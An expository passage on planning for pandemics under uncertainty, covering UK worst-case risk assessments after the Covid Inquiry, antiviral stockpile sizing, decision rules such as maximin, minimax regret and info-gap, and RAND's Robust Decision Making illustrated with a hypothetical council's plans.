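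In January 2021, the secretariat asked the Royal Academy of Engineering to review its assessment, which no outside body had done before. The academy recommended a range of scenarios for each risk and a cross-government study of how risks connect. It also advised officials to set priorities by impact and preparedness more than by likelihood, which is difficult to estimate with confidence for every risk. Walport, his successor Patrick Vallance, Whitty and the epidemic modeller John Edmunds all told the Inquiry they favoured using several scenarios.

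If planners give likelihood less weight, they can again keep imagining worse cases, because the limit on likelihood is what stopped them before. They can instead stop when a worse case would no longer change their plans. Whether R is 2.5 or 3, the council cannot provide enough beds and has to slow the infection and decide whom to treat first. Once it has planned for 24,400 patients, it learns almost nothing from considering 72,900. But a disease that mainly affects children would change the plan even if it put only 300 people in hospital, because the council would need paediatric nurses.

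### What a single worst case leaves out

In *Following the Science*, the philosophers Bradley and Roussos criticise how the British government used worst cases during the pandemic. They argue that a single worst case discards information that a decision needs. The worst case is an R of 3 whether the reasonable scenarios range from 1 to 3 or from 2 to 3, but the right decision may be different.

The council can check this with its own numbers. If R is between 1 and 3, the city will have between 100 and 72,900 patients after 30 days. The exhibition hall is big enough for any R up to about 1.72, so it is worth equipping while the council waits for better evidence. If R is at least 2, the city will have at least 6,400 patients, far too many for the hall, and the council should put most of its effort into slowing the infection.

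Bradley and Roussos also recommend that scientists state how confident they are in a range, as the IPCC asks its authors to do, so that ministers know how cautious to be. They suspect that ministers made little use of the range even when scientists supplied it. They had to infer this from published documents because COBR, the committee that handles national emergencies, does not publish its discussions.

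They also argue that a worst case that depends on a policy can't justify that policy. Suppose the council is deciding whether to close schools, and R could be as high as 2 if they stay open but no higher than 1.2 if they close. The worst case is then 6,400 patients with schools open and 300 with them closed. If the council closes them because it must prepare for 6,400 patients, its worst case becomes 300. But it can't justify keeping them open by citing a worst case of 300, since that number assumes they are closed.

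Similarly, in 2020 the modellers who advised SAGE, the government's scientific advisory group for emergencies, chose the values of R for their worst case with SAGE and the Cabinet Office, after the government had agreed which restrictions to ease. The worst case they reported therefore assumed that R would stay at those values. Bradley and Roussos think this may explain why outcomes were often worse.

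They do accept worst cases for what they call "downstream" decisions, which organisations make once the government has set its policy. A regional health manager deciding how many routine operations to cancel can take the policy as given, and it may be worth giving up a lot to avoid having more patients than the hospitals can treat.

A government can avoid the circularity by working out a separate worst case for each policy, changing only the policy and keeping the same assumptions about what it doesn't control, such as how infectious the virus is. The council would compare 6,400 patients with schools open to 300 with schools closed, and consider the harm to children in each case. The argument therefore applies to a single worst case that already assumes a policy, but not to a separate worst case for each policy. It is also weaker against the influenza scenario from before 2020, in which officials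 assumed no response. Ministers could learn from that scenario that doing nothing would be disastrous, but not what to do instead.

Knowing the worst case didn't make the UK's governments act urgently, either. According to the chair's statement on the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report*, all four knew that up to 80 per cent of the population could catch the virus in the reasonable worst case, with very heavy loss of life. The statement calls February 2020 "a lost month".

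### Counting patients in total or per day

Planners can also choose a sensible worst case but take the wrong number from it. Many wealthy countries have aimed to store enough antiviral drugs to treat about 25 per cent of their people in an influenza pandemic. Britain once held enough for 50 per cent, the share who would fall ill in its worst case.

These targets came from estimates of the total number of patients. Gani, Hughes and colleagues (2005), in *Potential Impact of Antiviral Drug Use during Influenza Pandemic*, concluded that drugs for 20 to 25 per cent of the population would probably be enough to treat every patient in a pandemic like those seen so far. They estimated that in a repeat of the 1918 pandemic, a 20 per cent stockpile would reduce deaths by about 53 per cent, while a 10 per cent stockpile would reduce them by only 17 per cent because it would run out during the second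 wave.

In *Transforming pandemic influenza antiviral stockpiling using a capacity-based approach*, Gavish and Huppert (2026) asked how many people would need a hospital bed on the same day. They made assumptions that favoured antivirals, with unlimited supply, treatment for everyone with symptoms, and a 30 to 60 per cent cut in the risk of needing hospital. They based their scenarios on American planning documents, and in each one 25 per cent of people fell ill. They assumed that American hospitals could take at most about 150,000 extra patients at once.

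| Scenario | Share of ill people who need hospital | Peak number in hospital without drugs | Peak with drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 1.25% | about 210,000 | about 150,000 |
| Severe | 6% | about 1 million | 400,000 to 700,000 |
| Very severe | 12% | about 2 million | 800,000 to 1.4 million |

In the very severe scenario, the number of patients is roughly five to nine times hospital capacity, even with unlimited drugs. If 25 per cent of 330 million Americans fall ill and 12 per cent of those need a bed, hospitals must treat roughly 9.9 million people. If each stays four days and they arrive evenly over six weeks, about 940,000 are in hospital on any given day. In a real epidemic, arrivals would be uneven, so the peak would be much higher. A bigger stockpile can't help, because everyone who is ill already gets the drugs.

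Gavish and Huppert then added measures such as social distancing to the severe scenario, lowering R from 1.56 to 1.12. The peak fell to between 80,000 and 145,000 patients, just within capacity. Only about 8 per cent of people fell ill, so a much smaller stockpile would have been enough.

They question whether governments should keep paying for large stockpiles that protect hospitals only in milder pandemics. But the drugs can save lives even when hospitals are overwhelmed. In the very severe scenario, they still keep 600,000 to 1.2 million people out of hospital at the peak, and the 2005 estimates suggest that many of those people would otherwise die. The factor of five to nine also assumes that the whole wave passes in six weeks and that nobody changes their behaviour. However, many severely ill patients would stay longer than four days, and a new strain might resist the drugs, so hospitals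 could be worse off than the model suggests. None of these doubts justifies a target based only on the total number of patients.

### What has changed in Britain

In its third recommendation, made in July 2024, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry asked the UK government and the devolved administrations to stop relying on single reasonable worst cases and assess a wider range of scenarios, covering both the different risks and the range within each risk. It also asked them to consider prevention, combined emergencies, long-term risks, vulnerable people and the country's actual capacity. Its fourth recommendation, set out in *Inquiry Recommendations*, was for a national strategy that considers many scenarios for each kind of emergency and that governments reassess at least every three years.

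In November 2025, Hallett warned against preparing only for another COVID-19, since being "ready for flu" had not made Britain ready for COVID-19. The next disease might, for example, be more dangerous to children. She advised governments to analyse scenarios separately and in combination, and to work out in advance which measures each might need.

Officials had already replaced influenza with a general pandemic whose route of transmission is left open, as shown in an extract from the classified 2022 assessment published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). But the scenario still assumes no mitigation. Half the population falls ill, about 1.34 million people need hospital treatment and 2.5 per cent of cases are fatal, which implies roughly 840,000 deaths, close to the old figure for influenza. Leaving the route open avoids tying plans to one disease, but gives planners less idea of what to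 buy, since masks, for example, help against airborne infections but not against those spread through drinking water.

The UK Government responded to the Inquiry's first report in January 2025. A later government update lists new guidance on managing crises and on scientific advice, published since that report. Officials also reassess national risks more often, according to the page for the government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025).

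The July 2026 register contains 87 standalone risks and eight linked scenarios. The reasonable worst case is still the standard. For a pandemic, officials again assume that half the population falls ill, though they now say the share could be higher or lower. They put the chance of such a pandemic at 5 to 25 per cent over five years. The register has one entry for a pandemic and another for an outbreak of an emerging disease such as Ebola. This looks similar to the old arrangement, though the classified assessment behind the register may contain more variety. The UK Government also says it prepares for consequences that many risks share, such as disruption to essential services, whatever the cause.

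The biggest departure was the UK Health Security Agency's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)*, published in June 2026. It contains 21 scenarios and one variation, covering five routes of transmission as well as extreme weather. Its separate scenarios for influenza and coronavirus pandemics fill part of the gap that mattered most in 2020. It still has one worst case for nearly every hazard, and only one scenario, a bad winter with several infections at once, combines hazards. It omits "Disease X", the name for a pathogen that nobody has identified yet, because UKHSA thought its method unsuitable for a purely hypothetical threat. UKHSA expects such a disease to resemble one of its existing scenarios. This is safer than expecting it to resemble influenza, but UKHSA is still assuming that the disease will be like something already planned for.

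The UK Government (2026) answered the Inquiry's second report in March. It had drafted operational plans for each catastrophic risk, setting out who would take decisions. But it responded in detail only to the 19 formal recommendations and passed the other findings to its policy teams. The lesson about multiple scenarios was not a formal recommendation, so the government did not answer it directly. The Inquiry asked for a wider range of hazards and a wider range of scenarios for each hazard, but in what officials have published so far, they have widened the range of hazards much more.

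### Choosing a handful that differ in kind

A useful set of worst cases varies what goes wrong as well as how many people fall ill. The council might start with these six.

| Worst case | What runs out or fails | What the flexible plan lacks |
|---|---|---|
| R is 2 and nobody reacts | beds | 3,800 beds |
| R is 1.65 and a third of the nurses are off sick | nurses | staff for nearly 300 patients |
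| The disease mainly affects children | paediatric care | suitable beds and nurses |
| A slow epidemic lasts a year | routine surgery and schooling | a date for giving nurses back to other wards |
| The disease is very deadly, but contact tracing can contain it | testing and isolation | any way to stop the spread |
| A moderate epidemic coincides with a long power cut | electricity and oxygen | a backup supply for the hall |

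The following checklist can help a planner build a similar set and check it.

1. List what the plan depends on, such as staff, supplies, electricity and public cooperation. For each, look for a plausible case in which it fails.
2. Change who falls ill, how the disease spreads and how long it lasts before making the numbers bigger.
3. State what response each case assumes. Include one with no response as a baseline, and work out a separate worst case for every policy under consideration.
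4. Include a case in which the response does more harm than the disease, and one in which two emergencies happen together.
5. Describe each case in the units that limit the plan. A hospital needs the peak number of patients as well as the total.
6. Look for large gaps. If one case has 200 deaths and the next has 820,000, write another in between.
7. Keep a case's likelihood separate from its severity, and don't drop a case just because nobody can estimate how likely it is.
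8. Ask people who would have to carry out the plan, and people it might harm, what is missing.
9. Stop when further cases no longer change what anyone would do.

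## Choosing between plans without agreed probabilities

When a council tests its plans in the futures it has built, usually no plan is best in all of them. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing a plan in this case, and two sensible rules can select different plans from the same results.

Suppose the council is now deciding how to respond to the epidemic itself. It could do nothing until hospitals start to fill (Wait), bring in moderate restrictions now and prepare stricter ones (Staged), or close almost everything at once (Hard). Its advisers estimate, in arbitrary units, the total harm from illness and restrictions under each plan in three futures.

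| Plan | Mild | Medium | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 5 | 40 | 200 |
| Staged | 20 | 35 | 90 |
| Hard | 60 | 62 | 70 |

If people disagree about how to weigh deaths against lost schooling, the council can draw up a separate table for each view and check whether the choice changes.

One plan dominates another if it does at least as well in every future and better in at least one. Whatever rule the council uses, it can drop a dominated plan. For example, it could ignore a plan costing 25, 45 and 95 in the three futures, because Staged is cheaper in each. None of the three plans in the table dominates another, because Wait is cheapest in the mild future, Staged in the medium one and Hard in the severe one. A council that plans for a single future will therefore pick whichever plan is cheapest in that future. If it plans for the mild future, it picks Wait, and pays 200 if the severe one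 arrives.

### Rules that need no probabilities

Let *c*(*x*, *s*) be the cost of plan *x* in future *s*.

**Maximin.** The planner finds each plan's highest cost, the maximum of *c*(*x*, *s*) over all *s*, and chooses the plan with the lowest one. The highest costs are 200 for Wait, 90 for Staged and 70 for Hard, so the council chooses Hard. The name comes from versions that count benefits, where the planner maximises the minimum benefit.

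**Minimax regret.** The regret of plan *x* in future *s* is *c*(*x*, *s*) minus the lowest cost of any plan in *s*. The planner chooses the plan whose largest regret is smallest.

| Plan | Regret if mild | Regret if medium | Regret if severe | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 5 | 130 | 130 |
| Staged | 15 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Hard | 55 | 27 | 0 | 55 |

The council now chooses Staged. Manski warns that people sometimes confuse minimax regret with maximin, although the two lead to the same choice only in special cases. For example, they agree when the best achievable cost is the same in every future, because regret is then the cost minus a constant.

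**Hurwicz's rule.** The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise between pessimism and optimism. The planner gives a weight *a*, between 0 and 1, to each plan's highest cost and 1 − *a* to its lowest, then picks the plan with the lowest total. The totals are 5 + 195*a* for Wait, 20 + 70*a* for Staged and 60 + 10*a* for Hard. Wait therefore has the lowest total if *a* is below 0.12, Staged if *a* is between 0.12 and two thirds, and Hard if *a* is above two thirds. At *a* = 1 the rule is the same as maximin. The rule uses only each plan's highest and lowest costs, so Staged could cost 89 in the medium future without affecting the choice.

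**Satisficing.** The planner sets a ceiling *k* and picks the plan that keeps *c*(*x*, *s*) at or below *k* in the most futures. With a ceiling of 100, Staged and Hard pass in all three futures, but Wait fails in the severe one. The council must then choose between Staged and Hard on other grounds, such as the cost in the mild future. With a ceiling of 80, only Hard passes in all three.

### When maximin is too cautious

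In 1975 the economist John Harsanyi published a well-known objection to maximin in reply to the philosopher John Rawls. Harsanyi imagined someone in New York choosing between a dull job there and a much better one in Chicago. To take the Chicago job, they would have to fly there, and the plane might crash. Someone who follows maximin stays in New York, however unlikely a crash is and however good the Chicago job is.

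The council could make the same mistake. If Hard cost 89 in every future, maximin would still rank it above Staged, even though Hard would cost only 1 less in the severe future, but 69 more in the mild one and 54 more in the medium one.

One reply is that Harsanyi's traveller knows that crashes are rare, while the council doesn't know whether the severe future is rare. Rawls had also recommended maximin only when the chooser has no reliable probabilities, has little to gain above the guaranteed minimum, and could suffer an intolerable result under the other options. The council meets the first condition but not the second, since Staged would save it 40 in the mild future. It meets the third only if a cost of 90 is intolerable and a cost of 70 is not. If Staged cost 900 in the severe future, maximin would be much easier to defend.

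Maximin also depends heavily on the most extreme future in the table. Suppose an adviser adds a future in which no measure works against the virus, so that Wait costs 500, Staged 501 and Hard 502. Under maximin, the council would then choose Wait, which saves 1 or 2 in that future but costs 130 more than Hard in the severe one. Minimax regret still leads to Staged, because the plans cost nearly the same in the new future.

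Maximin can differ from preparing for the single worst scenario, because which scenario is worst can depend on the plan. People often equate the two, and they do lead to the same plan in the council's table, where the severe future is the worst one for every plan. *Models for managing the impact of an epidemic* (Bienstock and Zenteno, 2012) shows how much the difference can matter. It models a New York hospital with about 20,000 staff that can call on 3,000 temporary workers, each for one week, during an influenza epidemic. The planner must fix the schedule when the epidemic is declared, without knowing how infectious the virus is or exactly when it will become more infectious.

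Bienstock and Zenteno compared two staffing schedules, using an index that rises steeply once patients arrive faster than staff can treat them. For the first, they found the scenario that would do the most damage if the hospital called nobody in, and chose the best schedule for that scenario. For the second, they applied maximin to the whole set of scenarios, looking for the schedule with the lowest worst-case score.

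| Scenario | No extra staff | Schedule for one worst scenario | Schedule for the whole set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst if nobody is called in | 4.58 (28 days overloaded) | 0 (none) | 0.05 (8 days) |
| Worst for the one-scenario schedule | 1.43 (20 days) | 0.71 (13 days) | 0.05 (8 days) |
| Worst for the whole-set schedule | 1.69 (21 days) | 0.69 (12 days) | 0.05 (7 days) |

The one-scenario schedule prevents overload in the scenario it was made for, but leaves the hospital overloaded for 12 or 13 days in epidemics that are less severe than that one when no extra staff are called. It calls in staff in large groups between days 27 and 52, so few are left if the peak comes later. The whole-set schedule calls in smaller groups over a longer period, with the last on day 63. The late groups are very useful when the peak is delayed, though they help very little in the scenario that initially looked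 worst.

The advantage is sometimes smaller. In a second example with slightly different assumptions, the two schedules did about equally badly when the hospital had only 1,000 or 1,500 temporary workers, because it needed all of them for the main peak. With 2,000, the worst-case costs were 0.03 for the whole-set schedule and 0.05 for the one-scenario schedule.

Maximin's guarantee also covers only the futures in the set. Bienstock and Zenteno tested their first whole-set schedule on a virus whose chance of infecting a contact rose to 11 per cent above the top of their range. When the change came on day 150, the cost was 2.17, compared with 4.13 if the hospital did nothing. The schedule still helped, but it protected the hospital much less well than it did inside the range, where protection was near-perfect.

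Caution can also favor looser restrictions. *Epidemic responses under uncertainty* applies robust control, a relative of maximin in which the planner guards against damaging errors in the model, to an epidemic and the economy together. Uncertainty about how contagious and severe the disease is leads to stricter and longer quarantines, while uncertainty about the economic cost of quarantines leads to looser ones. The first effect is stronger in this model because deaths are permanent and the economic damage is more temporary. A planner who thought long closures did permanent damage might choose differently.

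### Regret and the list of plans

Under minimax regret, but not maximin, adding a plan that the council doesn't choose can change which of the other plans it chooses. Suppose an adviser proposes Seal, which cuts the city off from the outside world. It costs 100 in the mild and medium futures, but only 10 in the severe one.

| Plan | Regret if mild | Regret if medium | Regret if severe | Largest regret |
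|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 5 | 190 | 190 |
| Staged | 15 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Hard | 55 | 27 | 60 | 60 |
| Seal | 95 | 65 | 0 | 95 |

The council now prefers Hard to Staged, although neither plan's costs have changed and nobody has chosen Seal. This happens because Seal lowers the best achievable cost in the severe future from 70 to 10, which adds 60 to every other plan's regret there. An official who wanted Hard could therefore get it by adding an extreme plan to the list, without expecting anyone to adopt it.

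Defenders of regret can reply that the council learns something from Seal. Before the adviser proposed it, the severe future seemed to bring at least 70 in harm under any plan, and now the council knows that most of that harm is avoidable. That is a fair reason to look harder for plans that do well in the severe future, but not a good reason to prefer Hard to Staged, since Hard avoids no more harm than it did before. The council can at least prevent manipulation by listing every plan it could realistically carry out before anyone calculates regrets, and then checking whether the choice changes when it removes one of them.

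A planner can avoid most of this problem by measuring regret against the best plan possible in each future, whether or not that plan is on the list. Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) do this for climate policy in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*. They built 100 models by combining different assumptions about population and economic growth, the climate's response to emissions, the damage from warming and the cost of cutting emissions. For each model they found the best path of emissions cuts, which gave them 100 candidate policies. They tested every policy in every model and ranked them by their largest regret. Because they had already calculated the best path for each model, adding another candidate would not change the other policies' regrets.

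The policy with the smallest maximum regret ends net carbon dioxide emissions in 2050. About 80 per cent of the candidate policies take longer to do this, and 30 per cent have not done it by 2100. Across the 100 models, average peak warming under the chosen policy ranges from 1.8 to 2.6°C, whereas some combinations of policy and model reach 5°C.

Cutting emissions too little did much more harm than cutting them too much. A policy that emitted about 500 billion tonnes of carbon more than was best had four times the average regret of one that emitted 500 billion tonnes too little, and its largest regret was fifteen times as high. The highest regrets came from models in which warming permanently slows economic growth, so a planner who found those models implausible might reasonably choose to cut emissions more slowly.

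Rennels and colleagues also calculated the policy with the best average result if all 100 models are equally likely. It reaches zero emissions nearly 30 years after the minimax regret policy, which they take as a sign that aversion to regret favours faster cuts. But when they ranked the candidates by average regret instead of maximum regret, the winner also reached zero in 2050. This is puzzling, because with equal weights, average regret and average result give the same ranking as long as both use the same units. For example, the council's plans have average costs of 81.7, 48.3 and 64, and average regrets of 45, 11.7 and 27.3. Each plan's average regret is 36.7 below its average cost, so the two rankings must match.

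Some of the 30-year gap must therefore come from something other than a dislike of large regrets. For example, the equal-probability policy was not one of the 100 candidates, and the study may measure losses on a different scale to calculate regret. The finding that cutting too little is much worse than cutting too much doesn't depend on this comparison, so it is better evidence for early cuts. However, the study assumes that governments never adjust their policy as they learn more.

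### Meeting a standard

Unlike regret, satisficing gives the council a result it can promise, such as keeping the cost below 100. The economist Herbert Simon introduced the idea in the 1950s as an alternative to searching for the best possible outcome. Van den End and Ben-Haim (2021), in *Robust Policy in Times of Pandemic*, argue that it suits economic policy in a pandemic better than planning for worst cases. Engineers can sometimes identify the worst load a bridge will face, but an economy can go wrong in too many ways for anyone to identify its worst case reliably.

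Satisficing doesn't have to mean settling for little, because the standard can be ambitious. In the 1930s, for instance, the US government could have aimed to reduce unemployment from 25 to 15 per cent and then to 5 per cent within two or three years. But a higher standard leaves less room for error, because more things can make the plan miss it.

Yakov Ben-Haim's info-gap theory turns this trade-off into a calculation. The planner starts from a best estimate of the future and asks how wrong that estimate could be before the plan exceeds the ceiling *k*. Let *U*(*h*) be the set of futures within distance *h* of the estimate. The robustness of plan *x* is the largest *h* for which *c*(*x*, *s*) stays at or below *k* for every *s* in *U*(*h*). The planner picks the plan with the greatest robustness.

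Suppose the council's best estimate is the medium future, and that costs rise in a straight line between medium and severe. The table shows how far conditions could move from medium towards severe before each plan exceeded the ceiling.

| Ceiling | Wait | Staged | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% of the way | 27% | over the ceiling already |
| 60 | 13% | 45% | over the ceiling already |
| 70 | 19% | 64% | all the way |

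The council chooses Staged if the ceiling is 60 or less and Hard if it is 70, with the switch at about 67. Someone who calculates robustness for only one ceiling may not notice this, so it makes sense to calculate it for several and show all the results.

The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich has criticised info-gap theory on two grounds. He points out that it is a form of maximin, since the planner looks for the worst outcome within each distance of the estimate. He also argues that it is local, because it examines only the neighbourhood of one estimate, which may be badly wrong under severe uncertainty.

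Ben-Haim replies that his method looks for how large an error a plan can survive, not for the worst outcome overall. A planner can do this even when nobody can put a limit on how bad the future might be, whereas ordinary maximin then has no worst case to work with. Sniedovich is right about the mathematics, but that alone doesn't make the method useless, since a council may well want to know how wrong its estimate can be before its plan fails.

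A more serious criticism is that the method is local. Suppose the council's best estimate is the mild future and its ceiling is 30. Wait stays under the ceiling for 71 per cent of the way to the medium future, and Staged for 67 per cent, so the council chooses Wait. Neither calculation includes the severe future, where Wait costs 200. A planner who doubts the estimate should start from several different estimates, or test the plans across the whole range of futures, as in Robust Decision Making.

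Van den End and Ben-Haim apply the broader idea of satisficing to Europe's economic response to COVID-19. They look for six signs of robustness: quick recovery of essential functions, several tools for the same job, the ability to change tools quickly, the ability to adapt over longer periods, spare capacity, and policies that work together. They find that European governments and the European Central Bank showed most of these signs. For example, governments combined income support with loan guarantees, and the bank considered two alternative scenarios alongside its main forecast.

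This is weak evidence that satisficing works better. Van den End and Ben-Haim scored the two approaches themselves and did not compare how economies fared under each. They also write that planning for the worst case could have implied a massive monetary and fiscal response, but Europe's actual response was massive too, with transfers and subsidies to firms and households in euro-area countries of about 4.5 per cent of GDP. A government using maximin might have spent just as much. Their warning about false confidence is more useful. If people believe that officials have dealt with the worst case, they may take risks that make the economy less stable.

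### Bringing rough probabilities back in

A planner who has some idea of the probabilities, but no agreed figures, can still use that information. The usual rule, as in predict-then-act, is to choose the plan with the lowest expected cost, which is the sum of *p*(*s*) × *c*(*x*, *s*) over all futures, where *p*(*s*) is the probability of future *s*. If the council treats its three futures as equally likely, Staged has the lowest expected cost, at 48.3. But the severe future then has a probability of one third only because the advisers happened to write three futures.

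A more useful question is which probabilities would change the choice. Suppose only the mild and severe futures are possible, and *p* is the probability of the severe one. Staged costs 15 more than Wait in the mild future and saves 110 in the severe one, so it is better on average when 110*p* exceeds 15(1 − *p*), which means *p* is above 12 per cent. Hard costs 40 more than Staged in the mild future and saves only 20 in the severe one, so it is the best plan only when *p* is above two thirds. Hurwicz's rule gives the same thresholds because every plan costs least in the mild future and most in the severe one.

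The council therefore doesn't need an accurate forecast. If one adviser thinks the severe future has a 15 per cent chance and another thinks 50 per cent, they can both support Staged. They only have to settle their disagreement if the threshold lies between their estimates. In general, the threshold is the extra cost of the precaution if things go well, divided by the sum of that cost and the saving if things go badly. Here that is 15 / (15 + 110), or 12 per cent.

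When the disagreement does cross a threshold, the planner can use maxmin expected utility, a rule that Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989. The planner collects every set of probabilities that seems reasonable, calculates each plan's expected cost under each set, and picks the plan whose highest expected cost is lowest. If advisers put the probability of the severe future anywhere from 5 to 30 per cent, the highest expected costs are 63.5 for Wait, 41 for Staged and 63 for Hard, so the council picks Staged. If their range is 1 to 10 per cent, it picks Wait. With a single set of probabilities, the rule is the same as minimising expected cost, and if the planner allows every possible probability, it becomes maximin. Widening the range makes the rule more cautious, but the planner has to justify where the range ends.

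*Uncertainty and decision-making during a crisis* (Berger et al., 2020) compares several of these rules using an example about school closures. Early in the pandemic, nobody knew how much children spread the virus, so the example uses three models. In the first, based on influenza, children cause most of the spread and every week of closure helps equally. In the second, based on earlier coronaviruses, children hardly spread the disease and closing schools achieves nothing. In the third, closures help at first but become less effective. In all three models, each extra week of closure costs more than the one before. If officials knew which model was right, they would close schools for 20 weeks under the first, 0 under the second and 10 under the third.

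| Rule | Weeks of closure |
|---|---|
| Expected utility, with the models equally likely | 10 |
| Smooth ambiguity | 12 |
| Maxmin expected utility | 13 |
| Maximin | 20 |

A simple example reproduces most of these results. Suppose week *t* of closure costs *t* units, and its benefit is 20 in the influenza model, zero in the second model and 20 − *t* in the third. Schools should stay closed until the next week's cost exceeds its average benefit. If the models are equally likely, the average benefit is (40 − *t*)/3, which equals *t* at 10 weeks. If an official rules out the second model and gives the others equal weight, the average is (40 − *t*)/2, which equals *t* at about 13 weeks. Berger and colleagues count a view that rules out the second model as reasonable, and maxmin expected utility follows the most pessimistic of the reasonable views.

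Smooth ambiguity is a milder form of caution. The planner calculates the expected result *R* under each model, applies a curve that counts bad results more heavily than good ones, and then averages the transformed results, weighting each model by its probability. Berger and colleagues used a logarithm for the curve. A curve that bends more sharply would represent a stronger dislike of disagreement between models.

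The maximin result of 20 weeks depends on how the planner measures outcomes. Berger and colleagues treat the influenza model as the worst case because it gives the lowest overall result. But an official could measure how much better off the country is than if schools had stayed open. The worst case would then be the model in which closure achieves nothing, and maximin would lead to no closure. Minimax regret does not depend on this choice of measure because it compares plans only within the same future. With the simple numbers above, it gives 10 weeks under either measure, since the planner loses 50 units compared with the best choice in either of the first two models and nothing in the third.

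Berger and colleagues deliberately kept their example simple. Officials choose only how long to close schools, not which schools to close or what else to do. Berger and colleagues also distinguish uncertainty within a model, such as the roll of a die, from uncertainty about which model is right and from the possibility that every model is wrong. The example leaves out that last possibility, which may well be the most dangerous for a new disease.

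### Whether choosing always implies a probability

Bayesians, who hold that people can express every kind of uncertainty as a probability, may think all these rules are unnecessary. If the council chooses Hard over Staged in the two-future case, it is acting as though the severe future has at least a two-thirds chance. On this view, the council should state that probability openly so that others can challenge it.

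Berger and colleagues answer that the Bayesian approach requires an official to state a probability rather than say "I don't know", but gives no guidance on which probability is sensible. It also treats a 50 per cent chance based on ignorance like the 50 per cent chance of heads from a fair coin. A Bayesian can reply, as Knight conceded, that the official must decide anyway.

The claim that every choice implies a probability is slightly too strong. Suppose one plan costs 0 in the mild future and 100 in the severe one, a second costs 100 in the mild future and 0 in the severe one, and a third costs 60 in both. No plan dominates another, but the third never has the lowest expected cost, because one of the other two has an expected cost of 50 or less whatever the probabilities are. A planner who uses maximin or minimax regret would still choose the third, and may do so to rule out a cost of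 100. A Bayesian could suggest tossing a coin between the first two plans, which would cost 50 on average in either future, but whichever plan the coin selects would still cost 100 in one of the two futures.

Even when a choice implies a probability, it usually implies a range. The council can choose Staged without settling on a particular chance of the severe future between 12 and 67 per cent. The Bayesian argument is still a useful check. If the council has chosen Hard by maximin but no member would defend a two-thirds chance of the severe future, it should ask what else justifies the extra cost.

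### What robustness costs, and who picks the rule

A robust plan gives up some performance in ordinary conditions. *Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity* (Blesch and Eisenhauer, 2021) shows this with an urn containing an unknown share of black balls. A player draws 50 balls, putting each one back, and guesses the share. The payment is 1 minus the square of the error. One strategy is to guess the share in the sample. Another is to move that figure a tenth of the way towards one half, so a sample with 20 per cent black balls leads to a guess of 23 per cent.

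The adjusted guess does better than the unadjusted one when the true share is near one half, where samples vary most and both strategies have their worst average results. Someone who uses maximin or minimax regret therefore prefers it. But it does worse when nearly all the balls are the same colour, and if every share is equally likely, the unadjusted guess earns more on average. Blesch and Eisenhauer argue that planners should weigh this loss when they decide how robust to be, instead of assuming that more robustness is always better.

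Theory doesn't determine which rule a government should use. In *Navigating uncertainty* (2021), a Bocconi University release about the school-closure work, the economist Valentina Bosetti acknowledges that picking the best rule is difficult, but says the approach can help remove bad options from the debate. Her colleague Massimo Marinacci suggests that officials first reach a decision in their usual way, then check whether any formal rule could justify it. The check could expose a mistake such as wishful thinking, and would help officials explain the decision to a later inquiry.

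The test is modest, though, because officials have so many rules to choose from that they can justify almost any plan. A mayor who wants Wait can use Hurwicz's rule with a low weight on the worst case, and one who wants Hard can use maximin. The council should therefore agree on a rule, and on any ceiling or weight it needs, before it sees the table of costs. Afterwards it can try the other rules to find out what its members disagree about. If they compare the plans by expected cost across all three futures, a councillor who still prefers Wait to Staged must believe that the severe future has less than a 12 per cent chance. One who prefers Hard must believe that its chance is above 57 per cent, or else explain why the city could bear a cost of 70 but not 90.

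## Testing plans for failure and setting triggers to change them

If the council chooses Staged, it brings in moderate restrictions now and prepares stricter ones, but it still has to decide what would trigger the stricter ones. It can work this out by looking for conditions in which its plan would fail. Robust Decision Making (RDM), which RAND introduced in 2003, is a systematic way to search for these conditions and improve the plan.

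### The RDM cycle

*A General, Analytic Method for Generating Robust Strategies and Narrative Scenarios* describes RDM as a process that planners repeat:

1. Propose one or more plans, often starting with the current one.
2. Run each plan through the same large set of futures.
3. Find the conditions that separate the futures where a plan fails from those where it succeeds.
4. Revise the plan to deal with those conditions, or design a new one.
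5. Compare what each plan gives up, and go round again until further changes aren't worth their cost.

*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water agency in Southern California, used the cycle. Its 25-year plan, adopted in 2005 without considering climate change, was to pump 75 per cent more groundwater and recycle seven times as much water. RAND later tested the plan in 200 futures. The agency counted the plan as failing in any future where the total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20 per cent above the best estimate. It failed in about 120 of them.

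RAND varied six uncertain factors, but the plan's main weakness was a combination of three: at least 10 per cent less rain, at least 3 per cent less of it soaking into the ground, and a larger effect of climate change on imported water than the agency expected. If any one of these didn't happen, the plan should do reasonably well.

| Plan | Futures in which it costs too much, out of 200 |
|---|---|
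| The 2005 plan, fixed for 25 years | about 120 |
| The same plan, with a check every five years and changes if supply falls too far behind demand | about 30 |
| The plan with checks, plus more recycling and more storage of surplus water now | 25 |

The agency chose the third plan. Making every improvement RAND considered would have removed almost all the remaining failures, but would have been much harder to carry out. Most of the gain came from the checks every five years, which required no extra building at the start. But the model assumes the agency always notices a gap and responds to it, which a real agency may fail to do.

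### Describing the futures in which a plan fails

The third step of the cycle is scenario discovery. An analyst looks for a short description, such as "R is high and people barely react", that fits most of the futures where a plan fails and few where it works.

Suppose the council tests its flexible plan, with 600 beds now and 2,000 more in the hall, in 1,000 futures. The analyst uses the same ranges as before, except that R can now be as high as 2.3. The plan runs out of beds in 200 futures. The analyst first tries to describe these as the futures where R is above 1.95 before anyone reacts and people cut their contacts by less than 31 per cent. That description fits 250 futures, and the plan fails in 160 of them.

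Coverage is the share of all failures that fall within the description, here 160 out of 200, or 80 per cent. Density is the share of described futures that are failures, here 160 out of 250, or 64 per cent. If coverage is low, the council will overlook many of the ways its plan can fail, and if density is low, it will worry about many futures in which the plan works.

| Description | Futures covered | Failures among them | Coverage | Density |
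|---|---|---|---|---|
| R above 1.95, contacts cut by less than 31% | 250 | 160 | 80% | 64% |
| R above 1.8, contacts cut by less than 22% | 250 | 188 | 94% | 75% |
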